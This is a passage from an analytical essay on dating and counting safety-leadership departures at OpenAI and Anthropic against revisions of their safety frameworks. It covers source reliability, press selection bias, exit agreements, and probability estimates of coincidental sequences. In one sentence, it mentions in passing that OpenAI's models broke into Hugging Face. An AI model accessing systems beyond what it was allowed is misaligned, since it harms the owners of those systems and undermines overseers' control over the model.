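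A listing would still improve the record, mostly for people above the heads of safety. At Anthropic, Item 5.02 would cover the chief executive and every director, all of whom have a formal say over the framework. This includes the majority of the board that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove. Being a trustee does not make someone a director, so changes among the trustees could go unreported.

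Less is known about OpenAI, because its draft is confidential and outsiders cannot see whom the company counts as an executive officer. Mia Glaese, its Vice President of Research and Safety, might qualify as the head of a principal function. But Glaese reports to the chief research officer, who seems the more natural choice, and the head of Safety Systems is one level below Glaese. Members of the Safety and Security Committee would probably also fall outside the rule if they sat on the OpenAI Foundation's board but not on the listed company's.

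So the law would generally provide no date for the departures that matter most to the sequence claim. Either company could report them voluntarily, but it would then also choose when to do so.

### The case for always using the disclosure date

A compiler could avoid many of these difficulties by dating every change by its disclosure. The disclosure date is public, so a second person can check it in the same post or announcement. Role-end dates often require guesswork, and a compiler who hopes to find a pattern may unintentionally guess in its favour. Using one kind of date throughout also has an advantage, since mixing announcement dates with last days can create a difference between companies that comes only from the dating.

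Companies and the people who leave them choose when to disclose a change. OpenAI's stock market filing is an example, although it did not concern safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had "recently" submitted its draft, and that it did so because it expected the news to leak. The disclosure date therefore reflects when OpenAI expected a leak more than when it filed. Anthropic announced its draft on the day it submitted it, so its two dates are the same. Comparing the companies by disclosure date would hide this difference.

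If a company handled the exit of a safety leader as OpenAI handled its filing, the timing could distort the record in either direction, and no fixed correction can deal with both. A company that wanted to avoid awkward headlines might hold back the news until after it had published a weaker framework, so that the departure would seem to have followed the revision. A safety leader who objected to the new framework might announce the exit just before it came out to attract the most attention, even after months without real authority.

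A role-end date that someone has stated publicly is harder to manipulate than the date of the statement. Defenders of the disclosure date can fairly reply that both usually come from the same interested people, and the only evidence for 16 May as the end of Leike's role is his own post. But many colleagues would have known if he had named the wrong last day, whereas he could have waited a month to announce his resignation without saying anything untrue.

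The objection also does not apply when the question is what outsiders could have known, because the public cannot react to a departure before hearing of it, whatever the company's reasons for the timing. The disclosure date is the right one for that question, along with the first-report date for changes that the press reports first or that are never announced. Using the disclosure date to mark the end of a leader's influence is a mistake, even though it would make the record tidier.

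When the role-end date is unknown, the compiler can usually still set limits on it, as in Sutskever's case. Vallone's role probably ended between her notice to colleagues and her last day. A framework revision in September 2025 would therefore have come before her role ended, and one in late January after it, but a revision in November could have come before or after. The disclosure date could be used to order the November revision too, but that order wouldn't show whether she still had a say in it.

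## What news reports, posts and automated trackers can establish

Jan Leike announced his last day at OpenAI in a public post. Few other dates in a record of leadership changes have such a good source. Most come from a leaked memo, an unnamed employee, or an article summarizing another article. A source that is reliable about one part of a change may also be useless for establishing another.

### Six kinds of source

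A memo that a reporter has seen is good evidence of what a company told its staff. Wired had one for its story about Johannes Heidecke's exit in July 2026. ThePrint's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle* relayed details that memos usually establish, such as who would oversee the safety teams and whom the interim head would report to. Memos are weaker evidence of motives, because executives write them partly to reassure people.

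Dates from a memo also tend to become ambiguous when other outlets retell the story. PYMNTS, citing Wired's report of Friday 10 July, wrote that Heidecke had informed staff "last week". That means the week of 29 June if counted from Wired's report, or the week of 6 July if counted from PYMNTS's own publication a few days later.

Unnamed insiders can reveal a change that the company has not announced, but they are less reliable about its size and causes. For example, The Information attributed the judgement that Aleksander Mądry's new job was less prominent than his old one to a single person who had seen OpenAI's message to staff. Insiders may also know less than outsiders assume. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was "very siloed", and that it was never clear who was working on them. Someone in that position could easily conclude that a team no longer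 existed when it had only lost its leader.

A company statement shows what the company will stand behind in public. It is strong evidence of appointments, and its usual fault is leaving things out. Even a denial can be informative. According to The Next Web, when OpenAI denied disbanding its preparedness team, it also named Saachi Jain for the first time as the executive to whom the work reported.

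Statements can also correct a misleading impression given by dates. A spokesperson told Obsolete that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela "was really closely involved in preparing" the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The dates alone might suggest that he no longer had a say in it, because he stopped leading preparedness about three weeks before OpenAI published that version.

A departing employee's own post is usually the best source for their last day and the roles they gave up, but it is much weaker evidence of the reasons. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, described three dismissals that autumn that the two sides explained very differently. OpenAI accused the three of a pattern of breaking its rules on handling information, but did not disclose specifics. Tomek Korbak posted that the company had told him, only verbally,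 that the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. He added that talking to METR was his job. Jasmine Wang posted that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her the access for recruiting and had not completed her request to remove it.

Both sides agree that OpenAI ended the employment of Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Korbak's post placed the firing in the previous week, and the Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, so they happened between 28 September and 1 October. A compiler can therefore enter a dismissal with a narrow range of dates, and should record the reasons as competing accounts. It is less clear whether the three belong in a record of leaders. Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, mentions that Wang co-led a program on safety cases, which are structured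 arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A loose rule might include her for that.

A LinkedIn profile can reveal a quiet role change but is a poor guide to when it happened. Job entries give only the month, and many people leave an old title up for months because they have no reason to edit it. A title still on a profile is therefore poor evidence that the person holds the post, but a change to "former head of preparedness", as on Candela's profile, is fairly good evidence that they have given it up.

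Lists compiled later are the weakest source. When Gizmodo published a timeline of OpenAI's safety departures in July 2026, its author admitted that it might be missing details. It omitted Mądry and Candela, who had changed jobs inside the company, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left. It also put Andrea Vallone's exit a year after Miles Brundage's, which would be October 2025. She told colleagues that month that she was leaving, but her planned last day was about two months later.

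Job titles are sometimes wrong in lists too. CTech, the English-language site of Calcalist, called Denise Dresser OpenAI's CFO in a list of recent exits, whereas Axios gave her title as chief revenue officer. One headline similarly mislabeled David Robinson as a "safety head".

The table ranks the six sources by how far a compiler should trust them for the day a role ended.

| Source | Best at establishing | Typical error |
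|---|---|---|
| 1. Leaver's own post | Last day, posts given up | Leaves out disputes, or gives one side of them |
| 2. Memo seen by a reporter | Successor, reporting lines | Relative dates shift in retelling |
| 3. Company statement | Appointments, official position | Omits awkward facts, often including the date |
| 4. Unnamed insiders | That an unannounced change happened | Misjudge what happened outside their own team |
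| 5. LinkedIn profile | That someone has given up a post | Stays out of date for months |
| 6. List compiled later | Names to look up elsewhere | Mixes kinds of date, garbles titles |

How the sources rank depends on the question. A memo is better than a post by the person who left for finding out who took over, since that person may not know or care. No single source is reliable enough to establish why someone left, and the most convincing evidence is an admission against the speaker's own interest.

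### How the Mission Alignment team acquired an exact date

In February 2026, Platformer was the first to report that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team "in recent weeks", but it did not give a specific day. Several later accounts gave one without citing new evidence about when the team ended.

| Source | Wording | What a compiler might enter |
|---|---|---|
| Platformer | "in recent weeks" | A range ending on the day of the report |
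| Çıtak, 12 February | "on Wednesday" | 11 February |
| San Francisco Download | "Tuesday" | 10 February, or possibly 17 March |
| AI CERTs | "on 11 February 2026" | 11 February |
| Gizmodo, July | "in February of 2026" | Some day in February |

The error was published within a day. Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, attributed the Wednesday date to Platformer, which had not given one. AI CERTs' *OpenAI Shake-Up Tests Future Of AI Safety Teams* gives 11 February as both the day OpenAI dissolved the team and the day Platformer reported it, which suggests how the error arose. Someone probably shortened "Platformer reported on Wednesday that OpenAI had disbanded the team" and made Wednesday the day of the disbanding.

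San Francisco Download's *OpenAI shuts down safety team as AI race intensifies* (2026) moved the event to Tuesday, for unclear reasons. Its page also has "Sunday, March 22, 2026" at the top, which is probably when the site was last rebuilt or someone saved a copy. A compiler who mistook it for the article's date would conclude that the team ended on 17 March, nearly five weeks after the news broke.

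Gizmodo's vaguer date looks safer, but it may be wrong as well. "Recent weeks" on 11 February could easily mean January.

Two of the four later accounts agree on 11 February because they repeat the same mistake, so choosing the most common date would not help. The right entry is a range from some time in January to 11 February, with Platformer as its source. A post by one of the team's seven former members could narrow the range.

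AI CERTs also wrote that Leike and Sutskever had both resigned "citing safety culture erosion". Leike gave that reason, but Sutskever's public farewell was warm.

### Two automated records

Automated trackers apply the same procedure to every item, but they can still present a disputed claim as fact. One example is *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an entry filed under 16 August 2026 in the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The monitor is run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The entry's summary presents the dissolution of OpenAI's preparedness team as a fact and does not mention OpenAI's denial.

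OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how such entries come about:

1. A news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups those about the same happening into an event.
2. Language models sort AI-related events into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible future harm) and unrelated events.
3. The models classify the individual articles too, and the event takes the most common label.
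4. A language model writes the title and summary from three articles by different outlets.
5. The system compares the summary with existing entries and merges those that match.

The fourth step is the main reason to be careful. The model writes the summary when the event enters the monitor, and the published method includes no later rewrite. The system handles events that are one to four days old, so it would have written this summary between 17 and 20 August. OpenAI issued its denial on 18 August. The summary may well have matched the coverage available at the time and never been updated. News that arrives more than four days after an event is likely to become a separate entry, so even a full retraction might not change the original one.

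The filing date also doesn't show when the change happened. The Financial Times placed the change at the end of July. AINauten's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team*, a summary of the newspaper's report, has the same date as the OECD entry, so 16 August seems to be a date of coverage. The OECD title omits the word "reportedly", which appears in both AINauten's headline and one published a day later, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026).

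The OECD's monitor was built to track harm, and it includes a leadership change only if a language model classifies the change as one that could plausibly lead to harm. It would probably leave out an orderly handover, such as the one between Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officers in 2024. The OECD warns users that it does not verify the information. An entry gives a compiler good reason to read the articles behind it, but it should never be the source of a date.

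Human editors can handle doubt better. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) draws on a separate collection of more than 750 incidents, which people curate from over 3,000 reports. Some of these incidents have no clear start or end. It is unclear, for instance, when the Dutch authorities began using the discriminatory algorithm that contributed to false fraud accusations against families in the childcare benefits scandal. One of the database's classification schemes lets annotators separate what is known from what is likely or possible. Under such a scheme, they would mark the move of OpenAI's head of preparedness as known and the end of the team as only likely or possible.

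The other automated record covers policies rather than people. ConductAtlas (2026) logged that OpenAI "updated its Frontier Governance Framework on July 21, 2026". The tracker had compared two saved copies of a web page and flagged one sentence as changed. The flagged text was actually a "Keep reading" list of links to other OpenAI posts, to which the site had added one.

The log lists the change as editorial and low severity. But to anyone who downloaded the rows without the descriptions, it would look like a framework revision 11 days after Wired reported Heidecke's exit. The loading indicator that the same tracker logged in September would look like one too.

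The entry has two smaller errors. In the saved text, the link to a post about teenagers and AI moved down one place and a link to a bug bounty dropped off the end, but ConductAtlas says the new link replaced the one about teenagers. The date is also a day late by California time. The tracker saved the new copy at 00:06 UTC on 21 July, when it was still the afternoon of 20 July in San Francisco.

Because the tracker keeps both versions, outsiders can find such mistakes, which they can't do with a leaked memo. Two dated copies prove that the text on a page changed between those dates, but they don't cover text that the tracker did not save. ConductAtlas counted only eight sentences on this page, far fewer than the framework contains, so it was probably monitoring an introductory page. OpenAI might be able to rewrite the framework itself without triggering an alert.

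### Which changes reach the press

A news tracker can only log what somebody has published. Sociologists who count protests from newspaper reports have studied this problem for decades, and *The Use of Newspaper Data in the Study of Collective Action* (Earl, Martin and colleagues, 2004) reviews this research. Selection bias arises because newspapers cover only some events, and description bias arises when they misreport the events they cover.

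The basic facts in newspaper reports were mostly accurate, and the most common fault was leaving some out. Journalists' impressions and inferences were much less dependable. This fits the coverage of Mission Alignment, where outlets agreed that the team no longer existed and that Joshua Achiam had a new title, but disagreed about what the team's purpose had been.

Selective coverage was a bigger problem. Reporters were more likely to cover a protest that was large, violent or close to their newsroom. Their usual assignments also affected which protests they covered. Some researchers found that protests got more coverage when their cause was already in the news, for instance because legislators were fighting over it.

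Each of these has a rough counterpart at AI companies. Well-known leaders and angry exits are more newsworthy than obscure leaders and friendly exits. Many technology reporters cover OpenAI closely. Public attention also rises and falls, so a safety manager's move that nobody would have noticed in a quiet month could make headlines after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. If companies also tend to revise their frameworks after such incidents, the press will report more leadership changes around revisions even if no more happen then than at other times.

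Newspapers covered about half of protests in studies of four Swiss cities and of Madison, Wisconsin, and a much smaller share in Washington and Minsk. Earl and colleagues point out that even 5% of events would be enough if they were representative. To check that, researchers need an independent list of events, such as police records, but nobody outside an AI company has a complete list of its changes in safety leadership.

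When there is no such list, comparing two newspapers can help estimate how many events both missed. In a European project that the review describes, half of the recorded protests appeared in both newspapers, and each paper alone covered another quarter. So for every 100 recorded protests, each paper covered 75, and the second covered 50 of the first's 75, or two-thirds. If the second paper also covered two-thirds of all protests, its 75 imply a total of about 112, of which both papers missed about 12.

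That calculation assumes that the papers found their stories independently, but AI news sites often do not. The Next Web, Engadget and CTech all learned about the preparedness team from the Financial Times. Their coverage overlaps almost completely, so the same calculation would suggest that the press misses hardly anything. The Next Web later acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

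The findings on protests apply only partly to safety leaders, and most of the differences make news reports less reliable. A reporter can watch a protest in person but has to learn about a reassignment from people with a stake in the story, which makes mistakes more likely, according to the review. Earl and colleagues count the "why" of an event among the basic facts that newspapers get right, but the reason for a departure is the least certain fact about it. They also suggest that other kinds of data may be better for studying the leadership of protest movements.

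Uneven coverage, like uneven leaks, is a reason not to rank companies by their reassignments. Nearly all the well-documented cases since 2023 are at OpenAI, but it seems unlikely that nearly all the changes happened there.

Personal ties could also affect which stories a reporter hears. Platformer's columnist discloses having a boyfriend who works at Anthropic. There is no sign that this distorted the Mission Alignment story, which OpenAI confirmed, and few outlets are as open about such ties.

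Comparing one company at different times is safer if the bias in news coverage stays constant. National newspapers' bias in covering protests in Washington changed little between 1982 and 1991, but one study found that local papers' bias shifted within three years. Press interest in OpenAI has grown so much since 2023 that bias in covering the company is unlikely to have stayed constant.

### What OpenAI's exit agreements kept out of the record

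The ranking puts leavers' own posts first for dates, but until May 2024 people leaving OpenAI had a strong financial reason not to criticise the company publicly. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper of Vox described the agreement that OpenAI asked them to sign. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Piper wrote that it barred them for life from criticising the company, and that even acknowledging the agreement breached it. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which Piper thought was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

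Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). He accepted that it "should never have been something we had in any documents" (statement reproduced in Pixel Envy, *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). The problem remains for a compiler, because a threat can keep people quiet even if no one carries it out.

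On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It was also releasing most of them from their non-disparagement clauses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Outsiders can't tell which former employees remained bound.

The clauses probably had little effect on the reliability of departure dates, since giving one's last day is not criticism, but they made the evidence about why people left less reliable. A friendly farewell from before late May 2024 is weak evidence that there was no dispute, and silence is weaker still. This applies to Sutskever's warm statement of 14 May, although there is no public evidence that he signed. The clauses did not silence everybody, since Leike published his criticisms on the day Vox's story appeared. But a record that relied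 on public complaints would undercount protest departures before that month, and could then show an increase only because people had become freer to speak.

That freedom may have shrunk again. In their letter of October 2026, Korbak and colleagues wrote that communications about their firing had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They have an interest in criticising how OpenAI treated them, but they had worked with those colleagues until the week before.

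### Why the latest months look calmer than they were

Quiet role changes become public with a delay, so any record undercounts the most recent ones. Candela's move took about three weeks to become public. The Financial Times reported the change to the preparedness team about two weeks after it reportedly happened. Sandhini Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, and Axios mentioned it in passing on 14 August, between two and six weeks later.

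Suppose a company makes four unannounced changes in each quarter of a year. Outsiders learn of one of the four in the quarter when it happens and of one more in each quarter after that. At the end of December, the record shows four changes for the first quarter, three for the second, two for the third and one for the fourth. The company seems to be making fewer changes, although the rate has stayed the same. A year later, the record shows four for every quarter of that first year.

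Widely publicized events do not have this problem, and the second half of 2026 was clearly eventful at OpenAI. The missing changes are those that received little publicity, and compilers need the most time for them.

Changes probably also take longer to become public than the delays seen so far suggest. A change made in 2025 or 2026 can't have been discovered yet if it takes two years to become public. For example, Agarwal chaired OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group in April 2025, and there is still no public date for the end of that role. Departures of less senior staff may only ever be reported as a total. In August 2024, a former OpenAI employee told Fortune that the company's safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

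Epidemiologists have a similar difficulty counting recent cases of a disease, because laboratories and doctors report them late. They estimate what share of cases is usually reported within, say, two weeks, and scale up the latest count accordingly. This works when there are thousands of cases and the delays are stable. With a few dozen leadership changes, finding one more or one fewer would change the estimate greatly, and the delays would lengthen if employees became more afraid to talk. Marking the latest months as incomplete is therefore more honest than scaling up their count.

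Framework revisions have almost no such delay, because companies publish them. A compiler who checks soon after a revision may therefore find no leadership change before it, but learn of one when checking again the following year.

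## How coding choices create or erase a sequence

Framework revisions should be easier to date than departures because companies publish them with a date. But a compiler still has to decide which dated documents count as revisions. That decision, together with the choices about people and dates, can determine whether the same few departures appear to form a pattern.

### Which documents count as revisions

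OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) presents the changes as targeted improvements, while a mixed outside review is titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. "Rewrote" seems fair. The new version lists twelve changes at the back. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, moved nuclear and radiological dangers to a list of subjects for further research, and set conditions under which it could lower its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones.

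This was a revision by any test, but someone compiling a record from news reports could still miss it. In August 2026, Constantin wrote that most of the framework dated to December 2023, when OpenAI published the first version. Anyone who relied on that sentence would think OpenAI had left its policy largely unchanged for more than two and a half years.

The Frontier Governance Framework of 28 May 2026 is harder to classify. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new document applies relevant parts of it to specific legal duties. By that description, the new document is the first version of a separate framework, not a revision of the existing one. The argument for counting it anyway is that it covers harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion risks OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework a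 year before, so the company's published rules did change in substance.

The length of the window affects which events are relevant. Andrea Vallone's planned last day was 148 days before 28 May 2026, and OpenAI had closed its Mission Alignment team at least 106 days before that date. If the new document counts as a revision and both events count as changes of safety leadership, a 180-day window includes both, but a 90-day window includes neither.

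Anthropic dates and describes every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in a changelog. The table compares the five versions from 2026 with OpenAI's two documents under three possible rules for what counts.

| Document | Date | Main change | Any change of substance | Change to thresholds or safeguards | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2 | 15 April 2025 | New risk categories and thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
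| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Separates company plans from advice to the industry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research | Yes, narrowly | Yes | No |
| Anthropic 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say over outside reviewers | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | No |
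| OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | New document for legal duties | No, a first version | No | No |
| Anthropic 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the research threshold again, and who sees full risk reports | Yes | Yes | No |

Counting every substantive change gives six revisions, five of them Anthropic's. Counting only changes to thresholds or safeguards gives five revisions, and counting only full rewrites gives two.

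Companies' own labels do not help much in choosing between these rules. In May 2025, Anthropic called version 2.2 a minor revision because it amended one footnote. But the amendment meant that Anthropic's next security standard, which it put into effect that month, no longer had to stop employees with sophisticated skills. Short edits can matter more than long ones, so the number of changed sentences is a poor test of a revision's importance.

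Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. The section describes revised thresholds and changes to which dates a report covers, what Anthropic may redact and how outside review works. This is some evidence that the company regarded the later versions as more than minor edits.

Whether a change tightens or loosens the rules also matters. Most people who make the sequence claim suspect that companies loosen their rules once an objector has gone. Version 3.2 gave an oversight body more power, so a departure before it would not support that suspicion. Version 3.4 both tightened and loosened the rules. It required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a public risk report, but cut the guaranteed readership of the unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

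Anthropic promises to publish each version of the policy on or before the day it takes effect, so the effective date is the latest possible publication date. The date at the top of the policy's web page, however, can change without a new version. In early December 2026, the page listed 2 December as the date of the last update, but the current version was still 3.4. A compiler who used the page's date as the policy's would record a revision that never happened.

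### Candela's three dates

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's move out of preparedness is the leadership change closest in time to version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. On Monday 14 April 2025, he wrote on LinkedIn that he had started his new job "three weeks ago", which suggests a start date of Monday 24 March. Obsolete contacted OpenAI for comment, and shortly afterwards, around noon on 15 April, OpenAI published the new framework. Obsolete's article came out later that day.

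| Date used for Candela | Day | Days before version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Role-end date | About 24 March 2025 | About 22 |
| Disclosure date | 14 April 2025 | 1 |
| First-report date | 15 April 2025 | 0, and some hours too late |

"Three weeks" is a round figure. If it means anything from 18 to 24 days, his role ended 19 to 25 days before the revision, so the rounding doesn't change the order. Dating the end of his role by the first report puts it after the revision, although a record that stores days but not hours would show a tie. A codebook therefore has to state whether an event on the same day as a revision counts as coming before it.

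A policy of about twenty pages appeared just after a reporter's question. Nobody writes, reviews and approves a document of that length in a morning, so the question could at most have affected the hour of publication.

Candela's formal authority over the framework may have ended before 24 March, because the Safety Advisory Group had apparently taken over governance by about mid-February, roughly 60 days before version 2. If so, he kept his title for about five weeks after losing part of its authority. A 90-day window before version 2 includes him on either date, but a 30-day window includes him only if the change is dated to 24 March.

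Dating the change from the end of his role makes Candela a fairly good case for the sequence claim. He led the work that the framework governs, he left that post, and OpenAI revised the framework about three weeks later. But there is no sign that he obstructed the revision, and OpenAI said he had helped prepare it. Although the company has an interest in presenting the change as harmonious, the timing fits its account, since most of the drafting must have happened while he was still in charge.

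A more ordinary explanation, which applies well beyond OpenAI, is that people often finish a large project before changing jobs. If heads of safety tend to leave when a new framework is nearly ready, their role-end dates will cluster shortly before publication even if none of them objected to anything. More accurate dating would not remove this pattern and would probably make it clearer.

### How many changes came before version 2

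The list below covers OpenAI from May 2024 to April 2025. Obsolete's article mentions all of these changes but does not give the date of Steven Adler's exit.

| Change | When | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike and the Superalignment team | May 2024 | Two exits and a dissolution |
| Aleksander Mądry | July 2024 | Reassignment |
| John Schulman | August 2024 | Exit |
| Miles Brundage and the AGI Readiness team | October 2024 | Exit and dissolution |
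| Lilian Weng | November 2024 | Exit |
| Steven Adler | November 2024 | Exit of a safety researcher |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | March 2025 | Reassignment |

On 27 January 2025, Adler posted that he had left OpenAI in mid-November after four years of safety work there. He left about 150 days before version 2 on 15 April, but announced it 78 days before. A 90-day window before version 2 therefore includes his exit only if it is dated by disclosure rather than by his last day.

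The next table counts the changes that preceded version 2 under several rules. Only the last two rows include Adler, because he was not a safety leader by the usual tests.

| Rule | 90 days | 180 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exits only, each person | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Exits only, bundled | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Exits and reassignments, each person | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Exits, reassignments and dissolutions, each separately | 1 | 4 | 9 |
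| Exits, reassignments and dissolutions, bundled | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Each separately, with Adler by last day | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Each separately, with Adler by disclosure date | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Depending on the coding rule, between zero and ten changes of safety leadership came before the same revision. A reasonable person could defend each rule behind the table's numbers, though some are easier to defend than others.

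These counts depend on a few judgements. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when Sutskever's safety role ended, so the table uses the date his exit was announced. If the role ended before 15 April 2024, the unbundled counts for 365 days fall by one. Classifying AGI Readiness as a policy team would remove Brundage and leave one exit in the 180-day column. The table also records the state of OpenAI's preparedness team in spring 2025 as a vacancy. Recording it as a dissolution would add one to the rows that count dissolutions separately.

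Whether there is a sequence within 90 days depends entirely on how one codes Candela and Adler. If only exits count, dated by last day, no safety leader left in the three months before OpenAI revised its framework. Including reassignments adds Candela, and also including researchers and dating departures by disclosure adds Adler. This last count is the weakest, because Adler had no part in OpenAI's decisions after November and the date of his post doesn't show who was involved when the company settled the text.

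After version 2 came out, Adler wrote that he was "overall happy" with the update but accused OpenAI of quietly dropping an earlier promise to test models that it had fine-tuned for risky subjects. He had left five months before the update, but a reader who saw only the disclosure date and this criticism could easily think he left just before the change he objected to.

The longer windows mainly show that OpenAI changed safety leaders often, so they support the sequence claim less than they seem to, even though every rule finds at least two changes within 180 days. With six bundled events in the year, an average 90-day period would contain about one and a half, and the 90 days before version 2 contained one. Counting only exits, the average would be about one, and those 90 days contained none. If anything, the period before the revision had slightly fewer changes than the rest of the year,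 although the numbers are too small to make much of the difference.

### How often chance alone produces a sequence

A more general check is to assume that safety leaders leave a company at random, regardless of its policies, at an average rate of *r* a year, and calculate how often at least one departure would fall in the window before a revision.

Let *w* be the length of the window in years, and cut the window into many short slices. Each slice has a small chance of containing a departure. As the slices get shorter, the chance that all of them are empty approaches exp(−*rw*). The chance of at least one departure is therefore

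1 − exp(−*rw*).

A 90-day window is 90/365 of a year, or about 0.247 years. At four departures a year, *rw* is 0.99 and the chance of no departures in the window is 37%, so the chance of at least one is 63%.

| Window | 1 a year | 4 a year | 8 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 8% | 28% | 48% |
| 90 days | 22% | 63% | 86% |
| 180 days | 39% | 86% | 98% |
| 365 days | 63% | 98% | Over 99% |

A looser definition of "safety leader" raises *r*, and a longer window raises *w*. Doubling the number of people who count as safety leaders is as likely to create a sequence as doubling the window, provided the added people leave as often as the others.

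Up to October 2026, OpenAI had about two departures a year under the strict test and nearly five under the loose one. At those rates, chance alone would put a departure in the 90 days before a revision 39% of the time under the strict test and 71% of the time under the loose one.

The same figures limit how much a departure can prove. If the theory is that a departure precedes every loosening of a framework, then finding one is certain if the theory is true and has the probability in the table if it is false. At one departure a year, the finding is about 4.6 times as likely under the theory as under chance, which is some evidence for the theory. At eight a year, it is only about 1.2 times as likely, which should barely change the view of a reader who was undecided beforehand.

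The main objection to the formula is that departures are not independent. People leave in groups, after a quarrel or a reorganisation. Eight departures a year that always come in pairs behave like four events, so the chance of at least one in 90 days is 63% rather than 86%. Bundling corrects for some of this. The rate also changes over time, so a company that loses people mostly in summer and tends to publish in autumn will seem to have a pattern. The formula gives a rough idea of what could happen by chance, but it should not serve as a formal test on a handful of cases.

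Frequent revisions also raise the chance that a departure will precede one by coincidence. The 90-day windows for Anthropic's five versions of 2026 overlap to form one unbroken period of 224 days, from 26 November 2025 to 8 July 2026. Even if Anthropic lost only one safety leader a year, the chance of a departure in that period would be 46%, and at four a year it would be 91%. One departure can also precede several versions, so a list that shows a departure before each revision may contain only one departure.

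### When only the month is known

Many dates are too vague to show which of two events came first. Suppose a leader changed jobs on an unknown day in March, and the company revised its framework on 20 March. If every day of the month is equally likely, the job change came before the revision with probability 19/31 (61%), on the same day with probability 1/31, and after it with probability 11/31.

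The compiler can enter that 61% in the count instead of a one or a zero. Ten such cases would add about six to the total, which is a better estimate than the ten or zero the compiler would get by always choosing the first or the last day of the month.

When a source gives only the month of an exit, it can be unclear whether the exit falls inside a window. Obsolete's list dates Brundage's exit only to October 2024. The 180-day window before version 2 opens on 17 October, which leaves 15 of the month's 31 days inside it, so from that source alone the exit has a 48% chance of counting. Brundage's own announcement, which is quick to look up, is dated 23 October, 174 days before the revision, so the exit counts.

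The assumption that all days are equally likely is often wrong, because jobs tend to end on Fridays and at the end of months. If the compiler gives half of the probability to 31 March and spreads the other half evenly over the month, the chance that the change preceded the revision of 20 March falls from 61% to 31%, and the more likely order reverses. Outsiders seldom know enough to choose between these assumptions, so a result that depends on the choice is weak.

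However carefully it is applied, the method accounts only for uncertainty about the day of a change, not about whether the change happened or whom it concerned. Multiplying the 61% by a guess that a disputed dissolution was 70% likely to be real would produce a precise figure supported by very little evidence.

### Mrinank Sharma and Anthropic's rewrite

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, made his resignation letter public on 9 February 2026 and gave that day as his last. Fifteen days later, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which no longer implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. People understandably connected the resignation with the policy change.

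On dates alone, this case is much stronger than Candela's. The disclosure and the last day coincide, so it doesn't matter which one is used, and any window of 15 days or more includes the exit. A 90-day window also counts Sharma's exit as preceding version 3.1, which came 52 days later, and version 3.2, which came 79 days later. A careless researcher could then report that a departure came before three of Anthropic's five revisions, even though all three matches involve the same resignation.

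The weakness is the premise that the person had a say over the framework. Sharma led a research team, so he counts as a leader under a test based on titles or on the people he managed. But he held no office under the policy, and there is no public evidence that he helped rewrite it. In his letter, he described how hard it was to let values govern actions, at Anthropic and elsewhere, but he did not mention the Responsible Scaling Policy.

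Anthropic was also almost certainly preparing the rewrite before he left. It published a complete new policy, which needed the board's approval, together with the first Risk Report and the first Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals for its safety work. Fifteen days would be very little time for all of that. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company had set at least one of the Roadmap's goals by 19 February, five days before publication.

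That does not show when the board approved the policy. Anthropic gave its reasons in the announcement, but not the date drafting began: tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and no company could meet the highest security standards alone. The final decision could have come before or after 9 February.

Sharma left 15 days before the revision, so his exit cannot have prompted Anthropic to begin the rewrite unless the company worked implausibly fast. He may have known the revision was coming and left partly because of it. The two events may also be unrelated. The record should show the 15-day gap and state that Sharma had no known role in the framework. A compiler who uses the framework test would not count his exit at all.

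### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

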